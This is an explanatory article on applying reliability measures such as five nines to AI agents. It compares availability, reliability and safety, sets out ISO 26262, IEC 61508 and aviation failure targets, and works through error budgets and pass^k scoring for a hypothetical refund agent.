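# Applying Safety-Critical Reliability Standards, Such as Five Nines, to AI Agents

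## What five nines counts, and how availability, reliability and safety differ

Five nines means 99.999% and usually refers to availability, the share of time that a service, such as a telephone exchange or a data centre, is able to respond. A service with five nines of availability can be down for a little over five minutes a year. An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over several steps by calling tools, which read or change things outside the model, such as a customer database or a payment system. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, and two runs of the same agent at the same task can differ.

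Suppose a retailer uses an agent to decide refund requests. Over a year, the agent responds to every request but decides one in twenty wrongly. The service is 100% available, so the retailer could truthfully advertise five nines of availability. Reliability is the probability of performing as required, over a stated time or on a stated number of demands. The agent's reliability is 95% per request.

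In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray of Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, defines availability as doing the right thing in time and reliability as not doing the wrong thing. Academic definitions are stricter than everyday usage. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines availability as readiness for correct service and counts any period of incorrect service as an outage. By that standard, the refund agent is not fully available. But ordinary monitoring records whether a response came back. Checking whether the response was right is much harder, because someone has to know the right answer.

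*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies the classical failure metrics to AI, using status data from platforms such as OpenAI. It defines a failure as any deviation from expected performance, which includes wrong answers. But status data mainly cover outages and degraded service, so metrics calculated from them are closer to availability than to reliability.

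### Availability and downtime

The standard formula for availability is

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

where MTBF, the mean time between failures, is the average stretch of working time before a failure, and MTTR, the mean time to repair, is the average time it takes to restore service. QNX, which makes an operating system for embedded computers, gives the example of a system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair: 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. Gray's example was a well-managed transaction system of the 1980s. It failed about once every two weeks and needed ninety minutes to come back, which works out at 99.6%.

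Availability depends only on the ratio of uptime to downtime. A service that dropped out for 36 milliseconds every hour would have five nines of availability, even though it would never run for two hours without a failure. Such brief outages are harmless for a web page, but they make the service useless for a calculation that has to run for a whole day without interruption.

An engineer can raise availability by making failures rarer or repairs faster. Tandem relied heavily on fast repair. Its machines carried spare modules that took over within seconds, so users saw a delay instead of a breakdown. The scheme depended on a property that Gray called fail-fast, meaning that a module either works properly or stops, and stopping signals the spare to take over. An agent that approves the wrong refund returns a well-formed answer instead of stopping, so nothing signals a spare to take over.

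The table shows the downtime each level allows. Google's *Availability Table* gives the figures up to five nines, and QNX's *Lies, damn lies, and statistics* gives the figure for six nines. The last column applies the same percentages to tasks.

| Nines | Percentage | Downtime allowed per year | Failures allowed per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 36.5 days | 100,000 |
| Two | 99% | 3.65 days | 10,000 |
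| Three | 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 1,000 |
| Four | 99.99% | 52.6 minutes | 100 |
| Five | 99.999% | 5.26 minutes | 10 |
| Six | 99.9999% | 31.5 seconds | 1 |

The target comes from telephone switching. *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (Toy, 1978) says the Bell System designed its electronic exchanges to be out of service for no more than a few minutes a year. Kuhn (1997), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that AT&T expected no more than two hours of failure in 40 years, or three minutes a year, which is slightly better than five nines. Bell's engineers met this target by duplicating the processor in each exchange, so that a standby could take over from a faulty unit. Hardware then accounted for only 20% of the processors' downtime. The rest came from poor recovery from faults, mistakes by staff and software errors.

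Bell also had a less famous target, which allowed an exchange to mishandle up to 0.01% of calls. That is four nines, counted per call, so the engineers behind the five-nines tradition measured time and calls separately and were more lenient about calls. They could be more lenient because, as Kuhn observes, a brief fault in a telephone network rarely does much harm, and the network can route calls around a failed exchange, whereas a few seconds of failure in the flight-control software of some aircraft may destroy the aircraft. Telephone companies also did not want five nines everywhere. The objective for local exchange networks was 99.93%, about six hours of downtime a year, because customers were thought unwilling to pay for more capacity.

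Computer makers later adopted the number. *ACME*, a 2002 set of slides by David Patterson, lists Cisco, HP, Microsoft and Sun among the companies that advertised 99.999%. HP's guarantee applied only in "certain pre-defined, pre-tested customer environments", and Patterson asked whether it accounted for the application and the operator. The same question applies to uptime figures for agents.

### Nines per task, per hour and per year

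Nines can also measure how often a system succeeds at its tasks. If p is the share of tasks that succeed, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and the refund agent's 95% is 1.3. *Nines of Reliability*, a section of Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, uses the formula to show why percentage points mislead. Going from 62% to 63% adds 0.012 nines. Going from 98% to 99% adds 0.301, about 25 times as much, because it cuts the failures in half. Each full nine cuts them by a factor of ten. To reach five nines, the refund agent would have to make 5,000 times fewer mistakes than it does now.

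The count is meaningless without a denominator. Take a failure probability of one in 100,000, which is five nines:

- **Per hour of operation.** A machine that runs continuously fails about once in 11 years. A fleet of 1,000 such machines has some 88 failures a year.
- **Per year of operation.** The machine gets through a whole year without failing, with a probability of 99.999%. Spread over 8,760 hours, that is roughly one failure in a billion hours, so the requirement is almost 9,000 times stricter than the hourly one.
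- **Per demand.** Everything depends on traffic. An agent that handles ten tasks a day fails about once in 27 years, and one that handles a million a day fails ten times a day.

All of these are called five nines, but none of them is the same as five minutes of downtime a year. For an agent that works only when given a task, counting per demand is usually the natural choice.

Google made a similar switch because its services run worldwide and some part of them is nearly always up, which made uptime uninformative. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, therefore defines availability as the share of requests that succeed. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99% can return up to 250 errors a day. For an agent, this measure would be close to reliability if "succeed" meant doing the task correctly. The refund agent would again score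 100% if it meant only that the server returned no error.

High volume also makes rare faults occur daily. *Five Nine Problems* recounts a software engineer's experience with code that failed on one input in 65,536, making it 99.998% correct. Code review and limited testing on random inputs both missed the fault, but the code failed within an hour in service.

Counting per task means judging every run against a standard. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody would say the brakes had failed, because they were not required to stop a car in that distance, and there can be no failure without a requirement. This is hard to apply to language models. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in production, notes that machine-learned models have no meaningful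 functional specification and that it may be unclear what a correct output would be.

Graders can check most refund decisions against a refund policy, but they have to use their own judgment to decide whether a summary of a competitor's strategy is good. If two competent graders disagree about one run in a hundred, reporting the agent's score to five nines makes little sense, because the last three digits would depend on who graded the runs.

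### Steps that must all succeed

An agent's run has many steps, and often a mistake in any one of them spoils the result. If the steps fail independently of one another, the probability that all of them succeed is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(run succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole run succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step run only 37% of the time. If the refund agent takes 20 steps per request and gets 95% of requests right, each step must succeed about 99.74% of the time.

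When failure rates are small, a run of n steps fails about n times as often as a single step. A run of 100 steps therefore has two fewer nines than each of its steps. For the run to reach five nines, each step needs seven nines, or a failure rate of about one in ten million.

The same arithmetic applies to services that depend on other services. In Gray's example, 90% of the database is available to 90% of the terminals, so the system is 81% available. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article on how Google sets its targets, says in its subtitle that a service is only as available as its dependencies taken together. An agent that cannot work without a model provider, a database and a payment system, each up 99.9% of the time, will be up about 99.7% of the time. This amounts to about 26 hours of downtime a year, not counting failures caused by the agent's own mistakes.

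The product rule assumes that steps fail independently, which is often false. Suppose all ten steps fail on one confusing task in a hundred, and no step fails on any other task. Each step still fails 1% of the time, but 99% of runs succeed, well above the roughly 90% that the product rule predicts. In general, ten steps that each fail 1% of the time give a run success rate between 90% and 99%, depending on how much the failures coincide. The product rule's estimate is close to the bottom of that range, so it is cautious for a chain of steps. It can also be too pessimistic because an agent sometimes notices and repairs an earlier mistake, so a run can succeed even if a step fails.

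With backups, by contrast, assuming that outages are unrelated overstates availability. If either of two services can do the job alone and each has three nines, together they have six nines if their outages are unrelated. If a tenth of the outages hit both at once, the pair has only about four nines. Gray acknowledged in 1985 that failures of paired disks were "not quite independent" in practice.

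### Reliability and safety

An agent's run can end in an accident even if every step meets its specification. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Safety therefore concerns consequences, while reliability concerns conformity to requirements, and a system can have either without the other.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, is her example of reliable parts in an unsafe system. When the landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as such legs normally do. The software engineers had been told that a signal of this kind meant the craft had touched down, so their program shut off the descent engines, as specified, and the spacecraft crashed. Neither the legs nor the software had failed. The mistake was in the design that joined them, so more reliable versions of both would have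 produced the same crash.

A tank of flammable gas shows the opposite case. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it is less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. The Carnegie Mellon chapter, which borrows this example from Leveson, instead suggests thinner, less reliable walls and a valve that releases gas before the pressure becomes dangerous. Similarly, an agent can be unreliable but safe. If it gives up on a third of its tasks and leaves every record unchanged, it performs poorly but does no great damage in most offices.

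The properties can also conflict. Google compares two faults in an application that stores contacts, one where profile pictures sometimes fail to load and one where a user's private contacts appear on another user's screen. The two might look the same in a count of failed requests, but Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down for the leak while engineers find the cause, deliberately sacrificing availability to prevent harm. Some safety engineers go further and regard reliability as the wrong target for safety altogether.

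Shutting a system down is a remedy only where being off is safe. A refund service can close for an afternoon, and customers will wait. An aircraft that depends on software for flight control cannot switch that software off in mid-air, so continued operation is a safety requirement. Whether it is safe to shut down an agent depends on what it controls and what happens if it stops halfway through a task. For example, an agent that halts after debiting one account but before crediting another leaves the money missing from both.

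## How carmakers, aircraft builders and plant operators set failure targets

Standards for cars, aircraft and industrial plants limit how often a malfunction may happen according to the harm it could do. They deal with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed. A car's brakes, for example, must work whenever the car is moving and must not come on by themselves.

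In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) names the main standards: IEC 61508 for industrial process plants and much else, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and DO-178C for aircraft software. All three grade functions by how dangerous a malfunction would be. The grade, or integrity level, sets how rigorously engineers must develop a function and, in some cases, how often its hardware may fail.

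### Grading a hazard in a car

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The current edition of the part covering the first steps is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). Work on its successor began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of DIN, the German standards institute.

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) follows these steps for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, using the first edition of the standard. One hazard it covers is unintended hard braking on a fast road.

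The analysts first defined the item, or system under study, along with its functions and boundary. The item was an ordinary hydraulic brake with anti-lock, traction and stability control. Adaptive cruise control can also request braking, but it lay outside the boundary. The analysts therefore considered faults in the connection that carries its requests, but not faults inside the cruise control.

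To find hazardous events, they next listed the commands that the brake's control module can issue. They considered whether each would be dangerous if the module gave it needlessly, failed to give it, or gave it too early, too late, too strongly or for too long. In one case, the module raises the brake pressure at all four wheels although neither the driver nor any other system has requested braking. The result is unintended deceleration, one of nine hazards in the study. In October 2025, for example, NHTSA stepped up an investigation of trucks whose automatic emergency brakes had come on falsely. It had reviewed 347 reports, with 24 crashes and one death linked to the fault, according to The Brake Report's *NHTSA Expands Probe into Daimler Trucks Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*.

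The analysts then rated each hazard on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. It does not measure how often the malfunction occurs.
- **Controllability** runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. When some Teslas braked for no apparent reason, most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the system, as The Brake Report's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* recounts. That would count towards a lower class.

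The ratings depend on the situation, so Becker and colleagues drew up 201 of them, combining speed, road surface, bends and hills, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians. A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, print the same table, so it is still in use. It has 36 cells, but when none of the ratings is zero, adding up the three class numbers gives the same answer:

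| Severity + exposure + controllability | Grade |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

QM stands for quality management and means that the carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough. ASIL D requires the top class on all three scales. A hazard takes the worst grade it receives in any situation. Unintended deceleration received a D because people drive fast in heavy traffic every day, a collision at that speed can kill, and the driver may be unable to prevent it.

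A fatal hazard can get a modest grade. The analysts gave S3 to a malfunction that makes the car swerve during an evasive manoeuvre with heavy braking. But such manoeuvres are uncommon, so exposure was only E2 and the grade was B. The ratings also involve judgment, and a difference of one class is enough to change the grade. For unintended acceleration at high speed, one analyst chose C2 and another C3, and they never agreed.

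### From a safety goal to a finished brake

Each hazard leads to a safety goal. For unwanted braking, the goal was rated ASIL D and was to prevent unintended deceleration under all operating conditions. Some manufacturers add a threshold, such as 0.2 g, so that barely noticeable deceleration does not count as a violation.

The analysts then traced what could violate the goals. The control module might command too much pressure because of a short circuit, a faulty chip, corrupted software parameters or an error in the logic that chooses between competing requests. They found 722 possible causes of unsafe commands across the whole system and wrote 198 safety requirements, 91 of them for the control module. Each requirement's grade comes from the safety goals it serves. Some requirements cover sensor checks. Another prohibits redundant parts from sharing a power supply, because one fault could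 then disable both.

Many requirements specify a safe state, an operating mode without unreasonable risk. If a braking system's control module fails, the system disables its electronic functions, leaves the driver with the mechanical brake and turns on a warning light. It must do this before the fault can cause a hazardous event, typically within 150 to 250 milliseconds according to Becker and colleagues. A refund agent's safe state could be to stop making payments and pass open requests to staff, but it would have to enter that state before the bank carried out a wrong payment.

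Engineers allocate the requirements to hardware and software. They can sometimes split a requirement between two elements and develop each to a lower grade, if they can show that the elements are independent.

Verification includes deliberately introducing faults. In one test that Becker and colleagues propose, a driver brakes lightly at 100 to 130 km/h. Testers expose the control module to electromagnetic interference, short-circuit the connection to the brake pressure sensor, or issue a false braking command that imitates a software fault. The car passes if it detects the fault, brakes only as hard as the driver asked, moves to a safe state and alerts the driver.

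The last step is a safety case, an argument that the system meets its safety goals, with the analyses and test results as evidence. The conclusion is that the system is free of "unreasonable risk", though some risk may remain.

### Hardware gets a number, software gets methods

For an ASIL D safety goal, ISO 26262 sets a hardware target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one per 100 million hours. If a million cars each run for 300 hours a year, that allows fewer than three such failures a year across the fleet.

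Engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of the components. Suppose the parts that could cause unwanted braking fail at a combined rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 50 times the target of 10⁻⁸. If diagnostics catch 99% of these failures in time, the remaining rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. The standard also sets separate targets for faults that can violate a safety goal on their own and for faults that can remain hidden.

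These calculations cover only random failures, which come from physical wear or chance and occur at a rate engineers can estimate from the components. They leave out systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or training and recur whenever the same conditions do. All software failures are systematic, because software does not physically wear out. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. A thousand copies would all fail that day, so an hourly failure rate estimated from their earlier record would be badly wrong.

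Daniels and Tudor are arguing against Ladkin and Littlewood, who don't accept that this rules out statistics. Ladkin and Littlewood agree that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those circumstances recur exactly. But nobody knows when the program will next receive an input that makes it fail, so they treat the failures as a random process. Their argument works best when the inputs in service resemble those in the record. The leap-year program doesn't meet this condition, because its four-year record contains no 29 February.

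For software, ISO 26262 prescribes development methods rather than a failure rate, as *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains. These methods include coding guidelines, static analysis (checking code without running it) and fault injection, and the requirements become more demanding as the ASIL rises. "ASIL D software" therefore means that engineers developed the software using the methods required for ASIL D, not that it fails less than once in 100 million hours.

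Such methods are hard to apply to a language model because they depend on engineers writing down what the software should do and tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A model gets most of its behaviour from training, and nobody can point to the lines of code that decide whether to grant a refund. IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements for software, and Ladkin reports that nobody he knows who is preparing its third edition sees how a deep neural network could satisfy the software part. Some of them are drafting a separate document for such networks.

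### Two ways of counting in industrial plants

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, and SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has two failure targets, because plants contain two kinds of safety function. Some functions act only in an emergency, such as a system that shuts down a reactor vessel when the pressure gets too high. For these low-demand functions, which by the standard's definition have to act no more than once a year, the target is a probability of failure per demand. Other functions act frequently or all the time, such as a controller that keeps a machine's speed within safe limits. They have a target per hour. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the bands:

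| Level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each level adds one nine. The low-demand figures allow a SIL 2 shutdown system to fail up to one time in a hundred, but an accident also requires the danger to arise. If the pressure gets too high once in ten years and the shutdown system fails one time in a hundred, the vessel is left unprotected once in 1,000 years.

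Five nines can therefore be a very strict target or a weak one. A failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand is at the strict end of SIL 4, but a rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour just misses SIL 1, because each band excludes its upper limit.

A refund agent that works through requests all day does not qualify for the low-demand column. A separate component that blocks dangerous payments might qualify, but only if the agent attempted such a payment no more than once a year. If the agent attempted one every day, a blocker that failed one time in a hundred would let through three or four dangerous payments a year.

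### One in a billion flight hours

In aviation, each failure condition has its own target. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, such as the loss of all flight controls. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for large aircraft, gives the permitted probabilities and accompanies the agency's rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024). DO-178C adds five levels of rigour for software, from A to E, which correspond to the five classes of failure severity.

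| Failure condition | Worst effect on people | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
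| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that 10% of such accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. They reasoned that all system failures together should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Analysing every hazard to check the total was impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

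10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹

These were rough assumptions, but the FAA keeps the 10⁻⁹ figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not treat the figure as a goal for the accident rate.

Nor is it enough to meet the number. No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The designer has to assume that any one part will fail during a flight and show that the aircraft survives. A catastrophe then normally takes at least two failures. For example, if a backup has failed unnoticed with a probability of one in 1,000, and the main system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, the rate at which both are lost is

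10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹

When a system fails only if two redundant parts both fail, each part can be much less reliable than the pair. But multiplying the parts' failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, so the FAA's guidance calls for an analysis of everything that could make both parts fail at once, including fire, bird strikes, maintenance errors and mistakes in the specification.

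The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so developers use what it calls development assurance to minimize design errors. They establish that the requirements are complete and correct, verify that the design meets them, and check that a fault in one part cannot spread. The more severe the possible effects of a failure, the more rigorous this work has to be.

DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so developers cannot treat "Level A" as 10⁻⁹ in a calculation. Published models predict software reliability from the structure of the code or from how quickly testers find defects. DO-178C offers no guidance on them because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". That judgment dates from 2011, when RTCA published the current version of the standard. Whether testing could provide more trustworthy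 estimates is a separate question, which also arises for agents.

The FAA does not quantify how often crews or maintenance staff make mistakes either, because it considers this infeasible at present. Designers instead have to show that the crew will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to take the necessary action in time. If an agent took over such a task, the guidance would provide no human failure rate to compare with the agent's.

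### Harm when nothing has broken

Suppose a car brakes hard because its camera system mistakes the shadow of a bridge for a lorry. The camera, the processor and the software are all working as designed. ISO 26262 does not cover this case because it excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when it is not malfunctioning (ISO, 2018).

ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that occurs because a function was not good enough for the situation or because people misused it in a foreseeable way. A limitation may go unnoticed for a long time, until the car meets a "triggering condition" such as unusual lighting. Engineers look for these limitations and triggering conditions so that they can improve the function or restrict where it operates. Scholz and colleagues note that engineers must also keep monitoring the function after release.

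Unwanted braking falls under ISO 26262 if an electrical fault triggers the brakes, and under ISO 21448 if the system misreads a shadow. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA found that the pattern of complaints matched the company's 2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This suggests, but does not prove, a design limitation.

Under ISO 21448, which has no equivalent of the ASIL, developers set acceptance criteria. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for choosing them. One is that the function should be at least as safe as the system it replaces, and another is that its benefits should outweigh any new risks. Developers then turn the criteria into measurable targets for particular kinds of driving situation, which they test in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

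Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how differently the same feature can be rated under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Their example lets drivers take their hands off the wheel when an AI system judges from sensor data that the road is suitable. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, they graded unintended activation as QM under ISO 26262, which requires no special safety measures. But if the AI wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs steering. Under ISO 21448, they rated the possible harm as severe (S2) and only normally controllable (C2), which calls for an assessment of the remaining risk. The example is hypothetical, and they assume that this risk turns out to be too high, but it shows that a low ASIL is not evidence that an AI component makes few dangerous mistakes.

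Most of an agent's mistakes are of this kind. When the refund agent misreads a policy and pays the wrong customer, the servers are running and the program has executed correctly. An unusually worded email may have been the triggering condition. The mistake could also be called a systematic failure, since training produced the weakness, but ISO 26262 controls such failures through the way people specify and write software, which helps little with a model. ISO 21448 is the closest match among these standards because it deals directly with how well the function performs, whether people programmed it or a model learned it.

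ISO 21448 is an imperfect match for AI agents because it relies on an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a function is meant to work. For hands-off driving, this might be divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds. Cameras and sensors can check such conditions, at least in principle. An agent that reads customers' emails can receive any text, and it is much harder to list the kinds of email it can handle safely. Scholz and colleagues add that the shortcomings of AI systems often have no clear deterministic cause, so engineers may see a mistake without knowing what triggered it. Newer standards for machine learning are meant to address this.

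### Five nines beside the safety targets

The table compares five nines per hour with the hourly safety targets.

| Target | Permitted failures per hour | Strictness relative to five nines per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five nines per hour | 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Hazardous condition in an aircraft | 10⁻⁷ | 100 times |
| ASIL D hardware | 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 times |
| SIL 4, continuous operation | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
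| Catastrophic condition in an aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 times |

Suppose an airline has 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. At five nines per hour, or 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour, a single catastrophic failure condition would destroy three aircraft a year, so this standard is too weak for anything that can kill people when it fails. At 10⁻⁹, the same condition would destroy one aircraft in about 3,300 years. Even if each aircraft had 100 such conditions, the airline would lose one aircraft in about 33 years.

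Five nines of availability is even less suitable, because it limits only total downtime. A brake controller that ran around the clock and slammed on the brakes for half a second every day would be working correctly 99.9994% of the time, which is better than five nines. Yet each incident would last at least twice as long as the 150 to 250 milliseconds that Becker and colleagues give as typical for reaching a safe state.

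The safety targets are in one respect more lenient than a success rate expressed in nines, because they limit only dangerous failures, whereas an agent's success rate usually counts every mistake. Suppose an agent controls industrial equipment, completes ten tasks an hour and has to meet the ASIL D figure of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. It may then fail dangerously in at most one task in a billion. If only one in 1,000 of its failures is dangerous, it may fail in one task in a million overall, so it would need six nines per task instead of nine. This lower requirement would apply only if someone could show that the other 999 in every 1,000 failures were harmless.

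Many agents would need no safety grade. If a retailer's agent issues a wrong refund, the error costs money but injures nobody, so its severity on the automotive scale is S0 and it receives no ASIL, however often it happens. The retailer may still want five nines, but for commercial reasons.

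## The view that agents should be held to a number of nines

A retailer has a commercial reason to want a number of nines. Unlike the claim that an agent is "usually right", a measured success rate helps the retailer choose between competing agents, plan for the wrong refunds they will issue, and decide whether staff should keep checking every decision.

Take the question of human review. Suppose a check by a member of staff costs $2, a wrong refund costs $50 on average, and the checkers catch every mistake. Checking then pays for itself as long as the agent's failure rate is above

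cost of a check / cost of a mistake = 2/50 = 4%

The refund agent gets 5% of requests wrong, so staff should keep checking its work. If a new version got 3% wrong, the retailer would save money by stopping the checks. The same calculation gives the number of nines a job needs. If a check costs $2, five nines is the break-even point only if a mistake costs $200,000. Supporters of numerical targets therefore need to ask only that somebody choose a number and measure the agent against it, rather than demand five nines everywhere.

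### The march of nines

The view's best-known phrase, "march of nines", comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. In a 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why driverless cars had taken so long. Karpathy said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thought his team had gained two or three nines in five years.

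Karpathy distrusts demonstrations because, in about 2014, he had a perfect drive around Palo Alto in a Waymo car and wrongly concluded that the technology was nearly ready. A car that fails on one drive in ten will still give nine out of ten passengers a perfect drive.

If each nine takes the same amount of work, that work prevents fewer failures each time. Going from one nine to two prevents 90 failures in every 1,000 drives, while going from four to five prevents 0.09. This is a reason to decide in advance how many nines a job needs. But the rule is an impression from one long project rather than a measured result, and Karpathy applied it only to work in which failure has serious consequences. He included production software, where a mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers, and left out casual programming with AI.

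Patel objected that language models already have much of the general understanding that self-driving teams had to build from nothing, so agents might add nines of reliability faster. Karpathy was not sure how much of that understanding came without further work.

### An error budget for an agent

Karpathy was explaining why reliability takes years, not proposing a standard. Nikhil Mungel, an engineer who builds distributed systems, turned the phrase into a management method in a guest post for VentureBeat. He borrows his tools from site reliability engineers, the people who keep large online services running. A service-level indicator is something they measure, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service-level objective is the value it should reach over a set period. The error budget is the number of failures that the objective leaves room for:

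error budget = (1 − objective) × number of requests

At Google, a team can release new features until it has spent its error budget, and then it stops releasing and works on reliability until the service is back within its objective. Developers want to ship changes and operators want stability, and the budget gives both sides a rule they agreed on beforehand.

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day and the retailer sets an objective of 99% correct decisions over 30 days. The error budget is 1% of 30,000, or 300 wrong decisions. If the agent gets 95% of decisions right, it makes 50 mistakes a day and uses up the budget in six days, after which staff would have to take over or check its decisions.

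A better version that errs on 0.8% of requests would make 240 mistakes, 60 fewer than allowed. The retailer could use that margin for a trial, such as sending some requests to a cheaper model. If it expects the cheaper model to err on 3% of requests, each request sent there adds 0.022 expected mistakes, so the trial can cover about 2,700 requests.

Mungel also illustrates how many nines a business might want, using a ten-step workflow that runs ten times a day. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, something goes wrong about every ten days, which he says still feels unreliable. At 99.99% per step, something goes wrong about once every 3.3 months, and the workflow starts to feel like dependable business software. By the product rule, 99.99% per step gives the whole workflow three nines.

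Ordinary monitoring misses wrong refunds, so the retailer would have to decide a random sample of requests again by hand and use the results to estimate how much of the budget has been used.

### How available the model services are

If five nines is read literally, as a standard for availability, an agent can be no more available than the model it runs on. Anthropic (2026) reports that its API, which other companies' software uses to call its Claude models, had 99.46% uptime over the 90 days to 26 August 2026.

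| Anthropic service | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 90 days to 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 99.17% | 99.46% |
| claude.ai | 98.82% | 99.36% |
| Claude Code | 99.02% | 99.38% |
| Claude for Government | 99.92% | 100.0% |

The API therefore had a little over two nines in both periods. It was down for about 18 hours in the first and 12 hours in the second, while five nines would have allowed 78 seconds. Only the government service did much better, but its figure is rounded to 100.0%, which is too coarse to establish five nines.

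For many agents, API downtime matters less than it seems. If the refund agent received 90,000 requests over the summer period, about 490 would have arrived while the API was down, and most of those customers could have waited a few hours. The agent would also have decided 4,500 requests wrongly, and waiting would not have corrected those decisions. Downtime would matter more for an agent that answers emergency calls, because its callers could not wait.

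### Success in one run and in every run

Two measures of task success have similar names and very different meanings. If an agent attempts a task k times, pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. For a task on which each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its tasks. pass@k suits work in which something can pick out the good attempt, as when a programmer runs each candidate program against a set of tests. A customer asking for a refund gets one run, and the next customer with the same problem gets another. The retailer wants both to come out right, which is what pass^k measures.

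The measure became known through τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the software company Sierra. Agents served simulated customers of a shop and an airline, following a written policy and using tools to change a database. GPT-4o, then among the best models, solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop's tasks was below 25%. Those scores are now only of historical interest, but the distinction between solving a task once and solving it repeatedly still matters.

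Two agents can both succeed in 90% of their runs even if one has a 90% chance of success on each task and the other always succeeds on nine-tenths of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Agent | Single run | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |
| Always right on 90% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first agent has eight nines by pass@8 but about a quarter of a nine by pass^8, while the second has one nine by both measures. A seller who advertises nines without naming the measure therefore tells the buyer very little.

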